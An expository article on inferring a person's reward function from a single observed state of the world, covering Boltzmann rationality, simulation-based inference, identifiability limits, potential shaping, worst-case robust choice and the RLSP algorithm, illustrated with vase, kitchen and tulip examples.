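# Inferring rewards from observed states by simulating the past: when preferences can and cannot be recovered

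## How a single state can carry evidence about what someone wanted

Inferring rewards from observed states means working out what a person wants from how they left the world. This is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the part of machine learning in which researchers infer a reward function from behaviour. A reward function gives each state of the world a numerical score that represents how much someone wants it. IRL usually starts from a recording of someone acting, such as the route a driver took or the motions of a person steering a robot arm. Here the observer has no record of what the person did and has only the observed state, which is the condition of the world when they look.

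People easily infer what someone wanted from what that person left behind. Someone who walks into a room and finds a tall house of cards on the table will step carefully around it. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, explain this caution by the effort the house must have taken to build, which nobody would have put in without caring about the result. Even a visitor who would enjoy knocking it down knows that this would count as destruction. The caution doesn't come from past experience, because most visitors have never seen an elaborate house of cards, and evolution is unlikely to have produced it, because hunter-gatherers never came across them. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, give the examples of detectives, who reconstruct motives from a crime scene, and teachers, who work out from unfinished homework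 what a pupil was trying to do.

All of these inferences depend on comparing the observed state with the states that other preferences would have produced. A house of cards is strong evidence of what someone wanted because a person with almost any other preferences would have left the cards in their box. The colour of the ceiling in a rented room is weak evidence about the tenant, who would have left it alone under nearly any preferences. Quantifying the comparison requires a model of how the world changes and a model of how the person chooses.

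### A model of the world and of the person

The usual model of the world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a horizon. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the person's action. "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on anything earlier. The horizon, $T$, is the number of time steps the person has acted before the observer looks. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

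Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use a reward that is linear in features:

$$r(s;\theta)=\theta^{\top} f(s)$$

A feature is a measured property of a state, and $f(s)$ lists the features of state $s$. In a room where a person, Alice, has walked around, the features might be the number of broken vases, whether she is standing on a carpet, and which door she has reached. The vector $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. A weight of −5 on broken vases means that each broken vase lowers the score by five. Inferring what Alice wants then only requires estimating a few weights, but it cannot reveal preferences about anything the features don't measure.

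For the person, the standard model is Boltzmann rationality. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward Alice can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and goes on choosing in the same manner afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational Alice picks each action with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably Alice chooses better options. At $\beta=0$ her choices are uniformly random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity they approach perfect rationality (*Human irrationality*, 2021). With $\beta=1$ and two options, she takes the better one about 73% of the time if its reward is one unit higher, and 99.3% of the time if it is five units higher. Mistakes that lose more reward are therefore much rarer. The inference needs some of this randomness to work, because under a model in which Alice always chose perfectly,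 a single mistake would give her true reward a probability of zero.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects two common justifications for this formula. One is that, among all choice rules that match certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour, it has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. The other derives it from bounded rationality, in which an agent has to spend energy to find out which option is best. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the formula from axioms, one of which is that an irrelevant option should not distort the relative preference between the others. A rival rule, under which the agent usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random, breaks that axiom. These are good reasons to favour the formula, but none of them comes from measuring how people choose, and there are other noisy choice models.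 Market researchers, for instance, often use random-utility models, in which a person maximises a utility that has a random component.

### Adding up the possible pasts

A history is a sequence of past states and actions that could have ended in the observed state. Call the observed state $s_0$ and the starting state, $T$ steps earlier, $s_{-T}$. The probability of the observed state under a reward with weights $\theta$ is the sum, over all histories that end there, of the probability of each history:

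$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\;\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Each term multiplies the probability of the history's initial state, the probability of each action Alice took, and the probability of each resulting state, given by the transition function $\mathcal{T}$. The weights affect this product only through Alice's choices $\pi_t$, so anything the observer learns about what she wants must come through those choices.

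To illustrate the sum, suppose Alice has crossed a room three times. Each time she could walk straight across, which breaks a vase if it is still standing, or take a detour. The straight route saves her effort worth one unit. With $\beta=1$ and each crossing treated as a separate choice, she takes the detour with probability 0.27 if she does not care about the vase. If breaking it lowers her reward by five units, the detour is better by four, and she takes it with probability 0.98. Only one of the eight possible histories, three detours in a row, leaves the vase intact. Its probability is 0.02 if she does not care and 0.95 if she does. The other seven end with a broken vase, and their probabilities add up to 0.98 and 0.05 respectively. An intact vase is therefore nearly fifty times as probable if she cares as if she does not.

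Now suppose Alice can also take either a carpeted corridor or a bare one elsewhere in the house, and neither shows any trace that she walked there. Both histories end in the same state, so the sum includes both. Their probabilities add up to one however much she likes or dislikes carpet, so the carpet weight drops out of the sum. Lindner and Shah use the same vase and carpet examples to explain why a state can contain a lot of evidence about one preference and none about another.

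To compute the sum, the observer must also know the world's dynamics beforehand. If vases mended themselves overnight, an intact vase would be no evidence of what anyone wanted. Shah and colleagues therefore call known dynamics a necessary assumption when a single state is the only evidence, since without them it is hard to tell whether people brought about a feature of the state or it would have been there anyway.

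### From likelihood to posterior

The formula runs from rewards to states, and the observer needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does the reversal:

$$p(\theta\mid s_0)=\frac{p(s_0\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(s_0)}$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior, the observer's belief about the weights before seeing the state. The state probability $p(s_0\mid\theta)$, read as a function of $\theta$, is the likelihood. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over rewards after seeing the state. The denominator, called the evidence, is the average of the likelihood over the prior, and it makes the posterior add up to one. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) note in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* that ratios of the evidence can also be used to compare models.

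If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Alice cares about the vase, seeing it intact raises that probability to 98%, but an observer who starts at 1% ends at only 33%. With one observation, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and no choice of prior is neutral. This includes the uniform prior, which is equal over some range and which many analysts choose because it looks impartial. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) caution in *Simulation-Based Inference* that a uniform prior still builds in a choice of scale, because a prior that is uniform over a quantity is not uniform over its logarithm.

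Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the algorithm that Shah and colleagues built on the sum above, returns only the set of weights at the posterior's highest point. That is enough when the posterior has one narrow peak, but it leaves out any other weights that fit about as well.

### Inference by running the simulator

The sum is often impractical to compute exactly. For example, four actions and twenty time steps allow more than a trillion action sequences. Running the model forward is much easier, because it only requires choosing some weights, simulating the person's actions, and recording the resulting state. The simulator is the full model that generates histories, including both how the world changes and how the person chooses. Simulation-based inference (SBI) methods estimate a simulator's parameters by comparing its output with data, without a formula for the likelihood.

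Deistler and colleagues introduce these methods with a thrown ball. The thrower always uses the same force, and the unknown parameter is the angle of the throw. A varying tailwind and measurement error add noise, so two throws at the same angle land at different distances. The prior is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. Suppose the measured distance is 13 metres. A flat throw can land there because it comes down early, and a steep one can because most of its speed is upward. An intermediate angle sends the ball too far. The posterior therefore has two peaks with a gap between them. Its mean could well fall in the gap, at an angle that hardly ever produces 13 metres, so a single-number answer can be misleading. Reward inference has the same structure, with reward weights in place of the angle and the observed state in place of the distance.

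Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is the older way to find that posterior. In its simplest form it goes as follows.

1. Draw an angle at random from the prior.
2. Run the simulator once with that angle and note the distance.
3. Keep the angle if the simulated distance lies within some tolerance of 13 metres, and otherwise throw it away.
4. Repeat many times. The angles that remain are approximate samples from the posterior.

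Delaunoy (2024) explains in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* that the samples would be exact if the tolerance could shrink to zero. But a tiny tolerance rejects nearly every simulation, and a large one accepts angles that fit poorly. ABC also needs a measure of how close two outcomes are, which is easy to define for a distance in metres but hard for the state of a whole house. Analysts often first reduce the data to a few summary statistics, and their choice of statistics limits what they can infer.

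Neural posterior estimation (NPE) replaces the accepting and rejecting with a neural network. For the ball, Deistler and colleagues draw 1,000 angles from the prior and run the simulator once for each, which gives 1,000 pairs of angle and distance. They then train a network that takes a distance and outputs a probability distribution over angles, $q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's internal settings. Training adjusts those settings to minimise the average of $-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$ over the simulated pairs, which is low when the network gives high probability to the angle that produced each distance. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, the distribution that minimises this average is the true posterior. Finally, they feed in the measured distance to get the estimated posterior. The trained network works for any distance, so 15 or 16 metres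 needs no new simulations, whereas ABC has to compare its simulations with each new measurement.

### What can go wrong, and what would help

Inferring preferences from a single state can fail because the state fits several candidate rewards about equally well, because the algorithm does not compute the true posterior, or because the simulator is wrong. These failures can look similar, but they need very different remedies.

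A quantity is identifiable when no two of its values give the same distribution of observations. The weight Alice gives to carpets fails this test, since every value of it gives the same probabilities for every state of the house. Observing more houses of the same kind or using a faster computer would not help. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call this structural non-identifiability. It arises from the model itself, where a change in one parameter may, for example, cancel a change in another. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists treating it as a numerical or software problem among common mistakes. A different kind of measurement does help, and a camera in the corridor would settle the carpet question. Failing that, analysts can rewrite the model so that it contains only quantities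 they can determine, for instance by fixing one parameter at a set value, though Wieland and colleagues note that this typically loses information about scale. A strong prior would produce a confident posterior about carpets, but all of that confidence would come from the prior and none from the state of the house.

Different values of Alice's vase weight do give different probabilities, but the evidence may still be weak. If she had crossed the room once instead of three times, an intact vase would move an observer only from even odds to 79%. Wieland and colleagues call a parameter practically non-identifiable when the available measurements bound it too loosely but enough further measurements of the same kind would bound it tightly. More data would solve this in principle, but a room has only one past, so further evidence has to come from other rooms or other times. That evidence helps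 only if Alice wanted the same things there.

A small change to the thrown-ball example can move it from one of these situations to the other. Without wind, a flat throw and a steep throw that reach the same distance land in the same place every time, apart from measurement error, so we can't tell them apart however often the throw is repeated. If wind pushes the ball for as long as it is in the air, steep throws scatter more widely, and we could identify the unknown angle from enough throws at that angle. A single throw leaves two peaks, one for each angle, with or without wind.

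Computation can also introduce errors, whether the data point to one answer or leave several open. For example, an NPE network that found only the flat throws would look more certain than it should. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested how often this sort of overconfidence occurs. They drew parameters from the prior, simulated data, ran the inference, and counted how often, say, a 95% credible region contained the parameters that produced the data. It should do so 95% of the time. According to Delaunoy's account, the experiments covered seven benchmark problems, from a toy model to gravitational waves, with budgets from about 1,000 to 131,000 simulations. Every algorithm, including ABC and NPE, gave regions that were too small on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worse with small budgets, but large ones did not always prevent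 it. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently raised the coverage, though not always enough. The check does not catch every failure, because an algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior will pass it.

When the computation is at fault, more computing can improve an inference and a better algorithm can improve it greatly, but more observations don't help. Chandra and colleagues show the benefit of a better algorithm for a problem in which an observer sees someone partway along a route and has to guess the goal. Earlier researchers simulated whole routes from start to goal and discarded those that missed the observed position. Nearly all of them missed it, so inference on a seven-by-seven grid took over 300,000 simulated routes per goal. Chandra and colleagues instead trace routes backwards from the observed position, favouring likely predecessors and then reweighting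 each route to correct for that bias. Every route now passes through the observed position, and ten per goal give inferences of comparable quality from the same snapshot.

Inference can also fail because the simulator is wrong. In the ball example, a strong gust that the model leaves out could carry the ball further than any simulated throw. This is misspecification, meaning that no parameter value makes the simulator match the process that produced the data. Sampling methods that evaluate the likelihood then tend to settle on the closest-fitting wrong value, while NPE may return an inaccurate posterior, according to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026). The gust is easy to notice because the distance falls outside everything the simulator produces. A steady moderate wind that nobody modelled would be worse, because the ball would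 land at an ordinary distance and the posterior would look normal even though its angles were wrong. More throws would only make the observer more confident in those angles. The check by Hermans and colleagues would not catch the error either, because it draws its test data from the same simulator. In reward inference, the simulator models both the physical world and the person, and either model could be wrong.

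Only a better model fixes this, and a better model usually has more parameters. Dax and colleagues describe the common practice of adding nuisance parameters, such as wind strength, which are of no interest themselves but help account for the simulator's inaccuracies. The analyst then averages over them. But each one is another unknown to infer from the same data. If an observer lets Alice's $\beta$ vary instead of assuming it is 1, the model of her becomes more realistic, but it also allows another explanation for a broken vase, since she may have cared about it and been clumsy.

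## Different rewards that leave the same state behind

Some preferences leave no evidence even in a complete record of what a person did, so an observer who sees only the final state cannot recover them either. To see which preferences these are, suppose an observer has watched Alice so often that they know her policy exactly.

Alice walks from the hall of her house to the study through either the kitchen or the garden. Both routes take two steps. She gets a reward of 2 for passing through the kitchen and 0 for the garden, so with $\beta=1$ she goes through the kitchen 88% of the time. The observer knows this figure and wants to infer the reward from it.

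### What complete behaviour leaves open

Many other rewards produce the same 88%. If the kitchen were worth twelve units and the garden ten, the difference would still be two. Adding a constant to the reward of every state adds the same total to all histories of equal length, so it changes none of Alice's choices. (It could change them if she were able to stop early, because a shorter history would collect the constant fewer times.)

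A larger reward can also be offset by more randomness in Alice's choices. If the kitchen were worth four units and $\beta$ were 0.5, she would again choose it 88% of the time, because the Boltzmann formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and $Q$. Doubling every reward while halving $\beta$ leaves that product unchanged in any world. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ from another source therefore can't distinguish strong preferences pursued carelessly from mild ones pursued carefully, and can recover only the ratios between rewards.

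A less obvious ambiguity appears once the reward may depend on the step Alice takes, including her action $a$ and the next state $s'$, as well as on the state $s$ she is in. Let $\Phi$ assign any number to each state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below one by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Potential shaping replaces the reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

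Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Phi$ is 10 in the kitchen and zero everywhere else. Alice now gets an extra 9 units of reward when she enters the kitchen and loses an extra 10 when she leaves. If she leaves one step after entering, the loss is discounted to $0.9\times 10=9$, which cancels the gain. If she lingers, she loses one unit for each further step, and the discounted total is still zero however long she stays. She therefore goes through the kitchen exactly as often as before, but someone who read the shaped reward literally would conclude that she likes entering the kitchen and dislikes leaving it.

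The cancellation works for every choice of $\Phi$. Over a history of $n$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to nothing as the history gets longer. With a finite horizon it does not, so there the potential has to be zero once the last step is over. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where Alice starts. Every action available in a state $s$ thus has its $Q$ lowered by the same $\Phi(s)$, and the Boltzmann probabilities stay as they were. An added constant is a special case: with $\gamma=0.9$, a potential of −10 everywhere adds one unit to every step.

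Preferences can also be impossible to recover when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose Alice plants a tulip bulb that is equally likely to come up red or white. She might value each colour at two units, or red at four and white at zero. Planting has an expected reward of two in both cases, and she has to decide before she knows the colour, so she plants equally often.

Finally, the observer can learn nothing from Alice's behaviour about the reward of places she cannot reach, such as a locked attic. If she were perfectly rational, the observer would also learn little about rooms she could enter but never does, only that they are not attractive enough to draw her in. A Boltzmann-rational Alice occasionally tries everything she can, so only the rewards of unreachable places remain unknown.

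### What the theorems establish

Researchers have worked out how far these ambiguities extend under different assumptions about the person and the world. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed a perfectly rational person. In the basic case, the world has finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows the person's whole policy. Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make this policy optimal, meaning that in every state, no other action would bring more expected reward than the one the person takes. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward from this large set that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. A computer can find such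 a reward efficiently, but nothing in the person's behaviour favours it over the others in the set.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that multiplying a reward by a positive number or applying potential shaping preserves the optimal policy whatever the transition function is. With any other added reward, the new optimal policy can be worse under the original reward in some world, unless one assumes more about that world. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to some kinds of partial knowledge of the transition function. If the observer knows the world completely, a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many more rewards than these. For example, Alice would always choose the kitchen over the garden, whether its reward was higher by a tiny amount or by a hundred units.

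Noise in the person's choices removes much of this extra ambiguity, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much each mistake costs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed a person who maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, which leads to a version of the Boltzmann formula. The observer knows the policy $\pi$, the transition function $\mathcal{T}$, the discount factor and the weight $\lambda$ of the bonus, which plays the part of $1/\beta$. Then for any function $v$ over states, exactly one reward

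$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces the observed policy and makes $v(s)$ the value the person expects from being in state $s$. Since the observer never sees $v$, they can choose it freely. In a house with 100 states and four actions in each, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies 300, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one, and 100 numbers stay open, one for each state. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that $Q$ mixes what the person gets now with what they expect later.

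One way to separate the two is to watch people with the same reward but different discount factors, or in worlds that work differently. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two situations differ enough, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Another way is to assume more about the reward. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) considered the same kind of noisy person in a world without chance, with one starting state, a finite horizon and a reward that does not change over time. There the probability of a history is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the ratio of two histories' frequencies gives the difference between their totals. In Alice's house, 88% against 12% is a ratio of about 7.4, or $e^2$, so the kitchen route must be worth two units more.

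Recovering the reward for each action in each state takes stronger conditions than recovering totals. Kim and colleagues showed that if Alice can get from any state and action to any other, a long enough horizon determines these rewards up to a constant exactly when the lengths of the world's loops share no common factor above one. A house in which she had to change floors at every step would fail this test, because every loop would have an even length. Adding one to every reward upstairs and subtracting one from every reward downstairs would change the totals of all histories with the same length and start by the same amount. A single place where she can stand still is enough to pass, so Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which it can stay put. Potential shaping adds no ambiguity in such worlds, because a potential that must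 be zero at the horizon would generally make the reward depend on time, which they rule out. Their result about totals can fail when actions have random outcomes. If the next room were random whatever Alice did, she would act at random whether she valued one room highly or none of them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the most complete catalogue of these ambiguities in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assume a finite world, an infinite horizon, a known $\beta$ and rewards that may depend on the next state. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the full distribution over histories determines the reward except for three kinds of change: potential shaping, shifts of reward between chance outcomes that keep the average the same (as with the tulips), and changes to the reward of unreachable steps. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement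 Learning* (2026) extends such results to worlds with continuous states and actions and a finite horizon. If rewards there depend on the state, the action and the time, the distribution determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping and changes to the reward on steps that have zero probability.

### From histories to final states

All of these results assume that the observer sees complete histories. Seeing only the final state leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward. As in the previous section, the probability of a final state is the sum of the probabilities of the histories that end there. If each history has the same probability under reward $\theta_1$ as under reward $\theta_2$, then each final state does too. Rewards that cannot be distinguished using complete histories therefore cannot be distinguished using final states either. Skalse and colleagues prove a general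 version, in which anything computed from a source of data inherits all of that source's ambiguity. The argument does not rely on Boltzmann rationality, so it holds for any model of how people choose.

The set can grow, as it does in Alice's house. The original reward makes the kitchen worth two units more than the garden, and an alternative reward reverses this. The kitchen history has probability 0.88 under the original and 0.12 under the alternative, and the garden history has probabilities 0.12 and 0.88. A hundred days of film would easily distinguish the two rewards. But both histories end with Alice in the study, so if neither leaves a trace, that state has probability $0.88+0.12=1$ under the original and $0.12+0.88=1$ under the alternative. More photographs of the study would not help, as with the carpeted corridor in the previous section. The house satisfies all the assumptions under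 which Kim and colleagues can recover the difference between the routes, so their guarantee for histories does not extend to states.

If the garden is muddy and her walks there leave footprints on the study floor half the time, a photograph of the study again gives evidence of her preference. Footprints then appear with probability 0.06 if she prefers the kitchen and 0.44 if she prefers the garden, so seeing them multiplies the odds that she prefers the garden by 7.4. A clean floor favours the kitchen by a factor of only 1.7, since half of her garden walks leave no footprints. Even many photographs would reveal only the difference in value multiplied by $\beta$, because the other ambiguities that remain when all her behaviour is observed also remain here.

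Extending the count by Cao and colleagues shows how much information an observer loses in general by seeing only the final state. In the house with 100 states, the policy has 300 independent numbers, but the distribution over final states has only 99. Even an observer who knew that whole distribution would leave at least 301 of the reward's 400 numbers undetermined, and an observer who sees a single state has only one draw from it.

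### A reward for exactly what happened

With so many numbers open, the reward that fits best may be useless. Lindner and Shah considered letting a neural network learn any reward it could from a single state, and expected it to end up with something like

$$R(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s=s_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s_0$ is the observed state. If one multiplies this reward by a large enough number, a Boltzmann-rational Alice will almost certainly end up in $s_0$ whenever the world lets her bring it about. The likelihood of $s_0$ then approaches one, and no other reward can beat that. According to this explanation Alice wanted the study to be exactly as it is, including the dead fly on the windowsill. A robot could learn nothing from it about any other arrangement of the room, since all of them score zero.

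The linear reward from the previous section, $\theta^\top f(s)$, rules out this solution. If the only features are for vases, carpets and doors, states that differ only in the fly must get the same score, and the observer has a few weights to estimate instead of 100 separate numbers. The choice of features, not the observed state, removes the degenerate reward, because someone decided beforehand that vases might matter and flies did not. Lindner and Shah keep the linear form in their algorithm because one state does not contain enough information to determine which features are relevant, and they learn the features from other data.

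A few well-chosen features reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated worlds, Alice has used up a battery to keep a toy train running. Their algorithm infers both that she wants the train to run and that she dislikes having batteries around, because either preference would explain the state about equally well. They also warn that the inferred reward will very probably be highest in the observed state, since the method assumes that Alice was pursuing her reward when she ended up there. A robot that starts in that state and follows only the inferred reward would then tend to do nothing. Lindner and Shah describe a related risk: if the observer doesn't know how the room looked earlier, the algorithm could infer that it was always like this and that Alice never did anything, although they did not encounter this in their experiments.

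### When the ambiguity does no harm

A robot seldom needs to know the true reward, only which action to take. If the same action is best under every reward that fits the evidence, a wrong guess among those rewards does no harm. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by defining a use of the reward as tolerating the ambiguity in the data if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same answer for that use. Suppose a robot has complete records of Alice's behaviour and has to act optimally in her place, in the same house. It can tolerate ambiguity from potential shaping, from the redistribution of reward between tulip colours, and from the unknown reward in the attic. It also doesn't need to know $\beta$, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

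The reply is much weaker for final states, even when the house and the task have not changed. Rewards that favour the kitchen and rewards that favour the garden both fit an unmarked study, but they recommend different routes. If Alice asks the robot to push her wheelchair to the study, the robot has to choose between the routes with no evidence.

Ambiguities that were harmless for imitation can also start to matter when the robot gets a task of its own. Shah and colleagues add the inferred reward to a task reward, with a constant that sets the balance between them. Suppose the shortest way to the robot's goal goes through a vase and saves effort worth seven units of task reward. If the inferred weight on broken vases is −5, the robot breaks the vase, and if it is −10, the robot walks around it. Both weights can fit Alice's behaviour equally well, one with $\beta=1$ and the other with $\beta=0.5$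 and all her other rewards doubled. The robot therefore needs to know the scale of Alice's reward when adding it to the task reward, even though it didn't need the scale to explain her choices.

Shaping can stop being harmless when the discount factor or the surroundings change. In the potential-shaping example, the extra 9 units for entering the kitchen and the extra penalty of 10 for leaving it cancel only at a discount factor of 0.9. For a robot with a discount factor of 0.5, the later penalty counts for only 5 at entry, so entering the kitchen brings a net gain of 4. How the observer records the reward also matters. Suppose they record the 9 units as a reward for taking the left-hand door in the hall, and in the robot's house that door leads straight to the study. The robot then gets the bonus without ever incurring the penalty for leaving a kitchen. If they instead tie the bonus to arriving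 in a kitchen, the shaping stays harmless under any floor plan, by the result of Ng and colleagues.

The tulip case is worse because a robot that can buy bulbs by colour has to know which colour Alice prefers, and her planting contains no evidence about it. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the robot's actions have different outcome probabilities from Alice's, a reward can fit her behaviour perfectly and still give those actions any expected reward. The theorem relies on that flexible form of reward, and a reward built from a few state features leaves much less room for such differences. Even so, in one of Shah and colleagues' environments, the robot broke a vase when its route differed from Alice's. Her route never came near the vase, so her reward could have put almost any weight on breaking it without affecting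 the final state. The algorithm inferred a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase to reach its goal on the other side.

### Choosing without knowing which reward is right

The robot still has to act when the remaining rewards would lead to different actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods pick one of the rewards that fit and act as if it were true. They object that these methods don't estimate how badly that choice could turn out. They also find the test by Skalse and colleagues hard to apply and too coarse, since it classes a problem as prone to failure without measuring how bad a failure would be.

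Their alternative starts from the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$, which contains all rewards that fit the evidence. For each possible choice $x$ and each reward $r$ in the set, a loss $L(r,x)$ measures how much worse $x$ is than the best choice would be if $r$ were the truth. The robust choice keeps the largest possible loss as small as it can be:

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;L(r,x)$$

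Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. It shows whether it is safe to go ahead or better to collect more evidence first.

One example of the method uses a simulated road that has three lanes with balls, squares and triangles on them. A person assigns these objects values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The evidence consists of one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between histories. Across all the rewards that fit this evidence, the answer ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 1.64. Still, the range includes zero, so the evidence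 does not establish which policy she prefers. The example is also small, and for simplicity the algorithm was given the exact policies and transition probabilities.

Under the Boltzmann model, nearly every reward gives the observed state some probability, so a single state removes almost no rewards from the feasible set and only makes some more plausible than others. An observer with a posterior could average the loss over it instead of taking the worst case, but where the likelihood is flat, as it is for the kitchen and the garden, the weights in that average come from the prior.

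The worst-case rule also depends on which preferences the observer considers possible. Suppose a robot faces a vase that Alice never went near, and walking straight through it saves one unit of effort. If the weight on a broken vase could be anything from −5 to 0, walking through could turn out up to four units worse than the best choice, and a detour at most one unit worse. Under the rule, a robot that has to commit to one route should take the detour, which spares the vase that the algorithm of Shah and colleagues broke. But if the observer also allows for the possibility that Alice enjoys broken vases, with weights up to +5, the detour could be as much as six units worse than the best choice, and walking through still at most four. The robot should then walk through the vase, even though the observed state is the same.

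## An unbroken vase and a basket of apples

Shah and colleagues designed RLSP for robots with incomplete instructions. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its way. People often forget to mention such preferences because the world already satisfies them, so they rarely have to think about them. A common remedy is to make the robot change as little as possible, but this also discourages changes that people want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot that buys coffee instead of making it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine. RLSP instead uses the state of the room to estimate which changes Alice would mind.

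Shah and Krasheninnikov start from an ideal method that would take far too much computation. For every possible reward, it simulates what Alice would have done and keeps the reward if the result is compatible with the observed state. RLSP approximates this by starting from some set of weights and repeatedly changing them in the direction that makes the observed state more probable.

### How RLSP finds the weights

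That direction is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which shows how fast the logarithm of the state's probability rises as each weight increases. The likelihood is a sum over all histories that end in the observed state $s_0$, and the gradient of its logarithm is a weighted average over the same histories:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}\, p(\tau\mid s_0,\theta)\;\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

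Here $\tau$ is a history that ends in $s_0$. Each history contributes the change in the weights that would make it more probable. The factor $p(\tau\mid s_0,\theta)$ is the probability that this history took place, given the observed state and the current weights. A history in which Alice walked in circles for an hour is improbable, so it hardly affects the average.

In a world without chance, the contribution of a single history is a simple difference:

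$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau\mid\theta)=\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t)\;-\;\mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T})$$

The sum adds up the features of all the states in the history. $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$ is the total of each feature that the model predicts from time $t$ onwards if Alice is in state $s$ and acts on the current weights. If all weights start at zero, the simulated Alice acts at random, and the model might predict that she will spend three time steps, on average, in a room with a broken vase. A broken vase stays broken, so a history that ends with an intact vase contains no such steps. The difference is 0 − 3 = −3, and RLSP lowers the weight on broken vases. The simulated Alice then breaks the vase less often, so the difference is smaller at the next update. The updates stop when the histories that end in the observed state have, on average, the same feature totals that the model predicts. If actions have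 random outcomes, the formula has another term to correct for luck, because Alice chose her action without knowing what would follow.

RLSP avoids going through the histories one at a time by using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. Many histories pass through the same state at the same time, and what happens next does not depend on how Alice got there. The algorithm can therefore merge these histories and keep only two running totals for each state. One update of the weights takes four steps.

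1. Work backwards from the moment of observation, after which no more reward follows. For each earlier time, compute $Q_t$, the policy $\pi_t$ and the expected features $\mathcal{F}_t$. The value of a state is $V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$, which takes into account that Alice chooses with some randomness.
2. For each state and action, compute how much the action changes the features Alice can expect:
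$$g_t(s,a)=f(s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')\big]-\mathcal{F}_t(s)$$
3. Work forwards from the starting state. Update the probability $p_t(s)$ that Alice is in each state, and the total $G_t(s)$ of the gradient contributions from all histories that have reached it:
$$p_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}p_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)$$
$$G_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\big[p_t(s)\,g_t(s,a)+G_t(s)\big]$$
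4. Divide the two totals for the observed state. The gradient is $G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0)$.

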